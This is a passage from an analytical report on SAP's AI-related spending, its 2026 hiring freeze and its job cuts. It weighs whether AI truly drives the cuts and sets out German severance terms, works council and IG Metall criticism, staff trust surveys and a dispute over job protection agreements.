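By the second quarter of 2026, cheaper cloud operation had stopped helping. SAP reported that the cost of running its cloud rose by 25 percent, while cloud revenue rose by 22 percent. Klein blamed one-time spending on test systems for the new AI platform and Joule Work, and the cost of cloud systems for customers who want their data under national control. SAP had also spent more on research and marketing and had just bought Reltio.

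These expenses could be hiding a gain in productivity. Klein asked analysts to "give us some time" and promised a healthier ratio of research spending to revenue over the following twelve months. The request was reasonable, because companies often pay for new technology before they have reorganised their work around it. But in July 2026 the benefit to SAP's profits was still mainly a forecast.

SAP's operating margin rose more than expected in the third quarter, Dow Jones reported in *SAP übertrifft Erwartungen und wird optimistischer für Cloud-Wachstum* (2026). Some of this improvement may have come from AI, but SAP had also stopped most hiring and internal travel on the first day of the quarter and booked some revenue that belonged to earlier quarters. SAP did not raise its profit forecast for the year, according to EconoTimes' *SAP Crosses €10 Billion in Quarterly Revenue* (2026), so it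 evidently did not expect a sudden jump in savings.

### The July 2026 freeze

On 1 July 2026, SAP's executive board emailed staff that the company would now recruit for only a few kinds of job, "mainly core AI roles". It paused travel to internal events unrelated to AI development and said it would look for savings with suppliers. The Next Web's *SAP freezes hiring and travel to shovel cash into AI* (2026) reports that SAP confirmed the measures and said customer work and critical AI projects would stay fully funded.

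According to HCAMag's *Microsoft prepares new layoffs, SAP freezes non-core hiring*, the board said in the same email that SAP was making "significant investments" in its products and AI capabilities and buying companies for their data and AI technology, so it had to balance where it invested and where it saved. *SAP wants workers to create new AI-powered jobs* (Hale, 2026) similarly describes the travel cuts as a way to spend more on AI.

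The freeze links AI to jobs through the budget. If an accounts team loses a clerk and SAP leaves the post empty to pay for AI tools in development, the team has lost a job because of AI, even if AI has automated none of its work. The remaining clerks may have more to do.

SAP's research spending rose by 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026, although development headcount rose by only 3 percent. When UBS analyst Michael Briest asked about the gap, Klein called it "the token effect". AI providers charge by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and SAP bills these charges to the departments that use the models. Klein also said that SAP had hired a few very expensive specialists.

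Research spending before share-based pay was about €170 million higher in that quarter than it would have been if it had grown only as fast as headcount. Additional token costs account for at most that amount, because it also includes the specialists and ordinary pay rises. Research spending had also been unusually low in the second quarter of 2025, which makes the increase look larger. An extra €170 million a quarter would pay for about 4,500 employees at €150,000 each a year, the figure JPMorgan's Toby Ogg assumed.

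It would also come to nearly €18,000 a year for each development employee, or about 12 percent of Ogg's figure. AI tools at that price would pay for themselves if they made developers more than 12 percent more productive. If Klein's average of 30 percent is right, SAP is getting good value and has reason to buy more. But SAP benefits financially only if it employs fewer developers than it otherwise would, or earns more from what they build.

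SAP had enough money for AI, as its share buybacks showed, and it expected free cash flow of about €10 billion in 2026. The pressure on costs came from its promise to investors that expenses would grow more slowly than revenue. Asam stood by that promise on the July call despite the extra spending on AI and acquisitions. Under that limit, each additional euro spent on AI left less for salaries, travel and suppliers. SAP could instead have accepted a lower profit margin for a year or two.

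### Whether AI is a convenient label

Companies have an incentive to blame job cuts on AI. Cutting jobs because of AI sounds like preparing for growth, while cutting them to raise the profit margin may suggest that management overhired or expects poor sales. SAP's shares rose 6 percent when it announced the 2024 programme. Chen also pointed out that many technology companies had overhired in 2021 and had been cutting jobs ever since.

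Journalists have been wary of SAP's wording from the start. In January 2024, Australian Financial Review's *White-collar jobs tumble, but shares soar as investors back AI future* called the announcement "euphemism-heavy" and accused SAP of presenting sackings as mere job changes, but accepted that AI was the cause. LeMagIT's *SAP envisage de se séparer de 9 % de ses employés* (2026) comes closer to calling AI a convenient label, remarking that the reason given for the reported 2026 plan is, unsurprisingly, AI.

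The charge fits the 2024 programme well. SAP had carried out a similar restructuring in 2019 without citing AI, and in 2024 it chose among volunteers by skills, location and cost, then hired thousands of replacements. SAP used the phrase "AI-driven efficiencies", but it is difficult to find any part of the programme that required AI to do an employee's work.

There is a good argument that AI reduced SAP's need for staff in 2026. AI coding tools have become much more capable since early 2024, and Klein has now given a figure for their effect during a results call, where misleading investors can have legal consequences. SAP also stopped most hiring in development, the function where it says AI helps most. A company that can handle its growth without new developers needs fewer people than it otherwise would, even if nobody loses a job. Critics who look only for departures would miss this effect,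 because headcount tables don't show jobs a company decided not to create.

SAP could also have good reason to cut before the savings appear in its accounts. In the 2024 programme, finding volunteers, negotiating and waiting out notice periods took more than a year. If Klein expects AI to do most of SAP's coding by 2029 or 2030, he can't wait until then to begin. In that case AI would be the real reason for the cuts, but SAP would be acting on a forecast and would risk letting developers go too early.

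The reply is much more convincing for development than for the rest of the company. Bloomberg reported that SAP had asked every department to find savings, but Klein has given no productivity figure for some of them. Where AI has not reduced the work, SAP would be cutting jobs to pay for AI or to protect its profit margin, and the remaining employees would have to take on the work of those who leave.

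## What works councils, the union and staff surveys say

SAP's employee representatives have mostly criticised how the company cuts jobs, rather than its claims about what AI can do. They say SAP spends too much on severance instead of training and tells them too little. They know the German leave terms first-hand because they helped negotiate them, but they are less able to judge why management wants the cuts, since they depend on what management tells them.

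SAP SE, the parent company, has a single works council for all its German sites, according to IG Metall's press release *Nathalie Boulay zur Betriebsratsvorsitzenden SAP SE gewählt. Pro Mitbestimmung geht leer aus* (2026). The European Works Council represents employees across Europe and has a right to information and consultation, but it can't veto job cuts. IG Metall, a large German industrial union, backs a list of candidates in SAP's works council elections. Eberhard Schick, who chaired the SAP SE works council until April 2026, stood on that list, so his criticism and the union's should not count as independent judgements.

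### The 2024 leave offer in Germany

SAP agreed the German terms of the 2024 programme with employee representatives and ruled out compulsory redundancies. Employees could apply for early retirement or a severance payment. SAP aimed the offer largely at people over 55, according to Eurofound's *SAP, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2024).

SAP did not publish the size of the payments. According to heise online's *Severance pay, retirement*, employees with 20 or more years of service could receive 33.5 months' salary, or €268,000 for someone earning €8,000 a month. Germany's dismissal protection law provides for half a month's pay per year of service if the employer offers it and the employee accepts redundancy without going to court. After 20 years, the same person would receive €80,000 under that law. SAP's reported offer was more than three times as much, which helps explain why so many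 applied.

By the deadline at the end of May 2024, about 5,300 employees had signed up, about twice the 2,600 positions SAP planned to cut in Germany. Company sources gave Handelsblatt the sign-up figure, which SAP would neither confirm nor deny. A spokesperson said only that interest was very high, "as expected", because both offers were attractive. SAP planned to tell applicants on 17 June how their applications stood. Those who received an offer would then negotiate a termination agreement.

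Handelsblatt's sources were well informed. Eurofound later recorded more than 5,000 interested employees. Managers had also told the newspaper there was "some scope for deeper cuts", and SAP enlarged the programme in July.

In the end, 3,479 employees in Germany left SAP. The table compares the sign-ups with the departures. Its split of the sign-ups is calculated from Handelsblatt's report that about 60 percent had applied for early retirement.

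| Offer | Sign-ups | Departures | Departures as a share of sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early retirement | about 3,200 | nearly 2,800 | about 88% |
| Severance payment | about 2,100 | more than 600 | about 30% |
| **Total** | **about 5,300** | **3,479** | **66%** |

Nearly everyone who applied for early retirement got it, but most of those who applied for severance stayed. SAP may have refused many of them because they were younger and had skills it would have needed to replace. Others may have withdrawn after seeing their offer or failing to find another job. Four out of five employees who left in Germany were early retirees, so age did more than any assessment of AI to determine who left.

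SAP agreed on what it called "objective" selection criteria with the works council before choosing among the applicants. This gave the council some influence, but SAP made the final decision.

### Departures in other countries

Much less is public about the departures outside Germany. Eurofound's figures imply that about 1,500 of the 8,000 positions in the original plan were in the rest of Europe and 3,900 on other continents, so nearly half the planned cuts were in countries where no European works council had a say.

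Dismissal is much easier in the United States, where most states let employers dismiss people without giving a reason, although federal law generally requires 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Still, SAP offered early retirement there in 2024, and more employees took it than the company had expected. Whether employees left by choice therefore can't be inferred from their country alone.

In countries where SAP used what Asam called "nonvoluntary measures", employees generally had less time to prepare than the German volunteers, many of whom stayed on the payroll until the end of the year. No public count of the dismissals exists, and no published breakdown of US leavers is as detailed as the German one.

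German employee representatives talk to the press, and German newspapers follow SAP closely, so the best-documented departures are those in Germany, which were also the best paid. An account of the 2024 programme based on them makes it look gentler than it may have been for employees in countries with weaker protection.

### Trust in the board

The main measure of staff opinion is SAP's internal "Unfiltered Pulse" survey, in which 59 percent of respondents said they trusted the executive board. In 2021 the figure regularly exceeded 80 percent. *SAP Employee Trust Reduces as AI & Cloud Restructuring Booms* (Sharma, 2025), published on the personnel news site SightsIn Plus, reported the result and mentioned an internal memo in which SAP's head of human resources acknowledged that the mood had worsened.

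Although the article is dated November 2025, employees probably answered the survey during SAP's 2024 restructuring, before the company announced the yearly cuts. Sharma writes that SAP announced its restructuring "in January" and expected to end the year with a similar headcount. Both details fit 2024, and SAP had closed that programme by the time the article appeared.

Sharma doesn't say who first obtained the results and gives no response rate, so it is hard to know how well the 59 percent represents the workforce. Trust may look lower than it was if employees angry about the cuts were more likely to answer, or higher if others feared that SAP could trace their answers. The memo is some evidence that trust did fall, because a head of human resources has little reason to exaggerate bad news about the board.

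The article plausibly attributes the decline to the restructuring, but the survey can't separate that effect from those of two other changes since 2021: the job cuts of January 2023 and a new rule requiring staff to work in the office three days a week. Heise online reported that the rule had caused angry protests at the beginning of 2024 and suggested that frustration with Klein's course might be another reason to take the severance offer.

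About 70 percent of employees still had confidence in SAP's strategy, 11 percentage points more than trusted the board. At least some of them must have supported the move to the cloud and AI without trusting the board to lead it. SAP was about to ask for more changes in the name of AI, and it was in a better position to do so than if staff had rejected the strategy itself.

In a separate survey, more than 51 percent of German employees said they would accept a similar job with a competitor. Sharma treats this as a sign of insecurity but gives no earlier figure for comparison. Many people in any company would consider a similar job elsewhere. SAP's staff turnover has since fallen, so few of them left. Either a weak job market for software staff or better morale could explain the fall.

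Pay added to the discontent in Germany. After the 3,500 departures, employee representatives asked for a rise of at least 5 percent but expected most employees to receive at least 0.72 percent, according to heise online's *Salary increases at SAP*. The second figure is a minimum, so the average rise was probably higher. Schick said the increase would not motivate staff "to fill the gaps created by the departure of many experienced colleagues". He was arguing for higher pay and had reason to stress low morale, but the gaps he described are a practical effect of early retirement that SAP's accounts don't show.

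### Reactions to the yearly cuts

When Klein announced the yearly cuts in July 2025, Schick said that replacing 1 to 2 percent of the workforce every year would change SAP's culture. dpa-AFX's *'Kulturwandel'* (2025) reports that he expected only voluntary departures but wanted SAP to spend the money on training, especially in AI, rather than on severance.

The 2024 terms give his argument some support. SAP reportedly offered a long-serving employee 33.5 months' salary, which would have covered nearly three years of training on full pay. But SAP would have had to keep paying the salary after that, and a salesperson close to retirement might not want to become a data scientist. Klein defended the cuts by saying that SAP needed fewer people in some jobs and more in others, such as AI and data. He also said AI would change practically every job in the company. The two sides disagree largely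 about how many current staff could learn the new work, and neither published evidence on that.

SAP's own researchers have since criticised companies for treating AI mainly as a way to save labour. They surveyed 4,016 employees and managers worldwide, apparently not SAP's own staff. Fore (2026) reports in *$250 billion SAP surveyed over 4,000 workers and managers* that 88 percent of the employees said AI had already changed their jobs, but half of these changes had come without proper guidance from superiors. Autumn Krauss, the research lab's chief scientist, wrote that organisations may be designing work for efficiency when they should design it for value. SAP sells personnel software, so it has a commercial interest in giving such advice. The survey does not measure conditions at SAP, but Krauss's point is close to Schick's.

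The European Works Council was harsher than Schick. In an internal email that Handelsblatt obtained in autumn 2025, it expressed "deep concern" about the yearly cuts and warned of "long-term damage" to the company. Its chairman, Andreas Hahn, told the newspaper that the cuts seemed to serve short-term financial goals more than a strategic transformation. He feared that the board could make job cuts a permanent tool for meeting its financial targets.

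According to heise online, the council also complained of a "lack of transparent and clear communication" about the planned savings and their effects on sites and customers. The council knows what SAP has told it, so its complaint is strong evidence about the process. But the complaint also weakens Hahn's judgement of the motive. If SAP had not explained to the council how large the cuts would be or where they would fall, Hahn had to infer the reasons from outside.

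His inference was still reasonable. In July 2025 Klein had said that SAP's workforce would grow more slowly than revenue, and yearly cuts help SAP keep its promise to investors about expenses whether or not AI has made a particular job unnecessary. But "short-term" is doubtful, since SAP has kept the same goal for 2027. SAP replied in general terms about changes in its industry and did not address the charge that it made the cuts to meet financial targets.

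### The dispute over German job protection

Reports conflict on whether SAP's employees in Germany are protected from dismissal after 2026. Bloomberg reported that the works council had negotiated a job guarantee this year that lasts until 2028. WirtschaftsWoche made the same claim, citing a Handelsblatt report from early October. Heise online, citing Cornelißen, wrote that the existing job security agreement expires at the end of 2026.

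IG Metall's Heidelberg branch criticised the new framework agreement on 1 October, arguing that it protected severance payments but not jobs. According to Cornelißen, the union objected that the agreement does not expressly rule out compulsory redundancies and mainly regulates the size of severance payments.

The most likely way to reconcile these accounts is that the express ban on compulsory redundancies ends on 31 December 2026 and agreed severance terms replace it. SAP and the works council evidently reached a new agreement in 2026. If it runs until 2028 and sets terms for people who lose their jobs, a journalist could easily have mistaken it for an extension of the old guarantee. In 2025, before the dispute began, heise online reported that the existing protection lasted until 2026.

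The union has an interest in describing the new agreement as weak. Its list won the most votes in the March 2026 works council election, taking 24 percent and 11 of the 45 seats, but got none of the three leadership posts. The council chose Nathalie Boulay, from a list with seven seats, to succeed Schick. IG Metall complained that many council members still had reservations about unions, and Schick said a united council could achieve more for employees on AI. If the new leadership negotiated the agreement, as the October reports suggest, the union was judging its rivals' work.

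That rivalry may have influenced IG Metall's tone, but it is less likely to have led the union to misstate the text, because SAP's employees could easily check whether the agreement bans compulsory redundancies and expose a false claim. The new council leadership would benefit if the press called its agreement a guarantee. Bloomberg and Handelsblatt may not be independent sources, because one may have relied on the other, and the same applies to heise online and IG Metall.

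Employees may also have some protection without an express ban on dismissals. For instance, SAP could have promised to offer voluntary leave before dismissing anyone, and high severance payments would in any case make dismissals less attractive. The full text of the agreement would settle this, but it is not public. Cornelißen sensibly advises employees to ask their works council what their own agreement promises.

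Klein told the weekly Die Zeit that he could not promise every job would exist in exactly the same form in twelve months. He was talking about how work will change, and someone who moves to a new role at SAP has kept their employment, but Unternehmen-Heute's *SAP gibt keine Jobgarantie bei KI-Transformation* presents the remark as a refusal to guarantee jobs. Klein would neither confirm nor deny the reported 2026 plan.

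The announcement expected in January 2027 would come a few weeks after the old protection agreement expires. SAP usually announces restructurings in January, so the date alone is weak evidence that it was waiting for the agreement to end.

Even without a guarantee, SAP could not dismiss people in Germany as easily as in the United States. German law requires an employer to show that the job is no longer needed and that it has no other suitable post for the employee. When choosing among people who do comparable work, the employer must generally protect those who are older, have served longer, support dependants or have a severe disability, although it may leave employees whose skills it particularly needs out of this comparison. Compulsory redundancies would therefore tend to affect younger employees with short service, whereas the 2024 programme mostly removed older ones.

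The two readings would lead to different results if too few people volunteered. If SAP wanted 3,000 of the 10,000 cuts to come from Germany but only 2,000 employees there accepted an offer, a guarantee until 2028 would force it to improve the offer, give up the other 1,000 cuts or make them in other countries. The trade-off WirtschaftsWoche's insider described between German volunteers and American cuts matters most to American staff in this situation. Without a guarantee, SAP could also dismiss the other 1,000 employees in Germany, but it would still have a reason to look abroad first because German dismissals would probably take longer and cost more.
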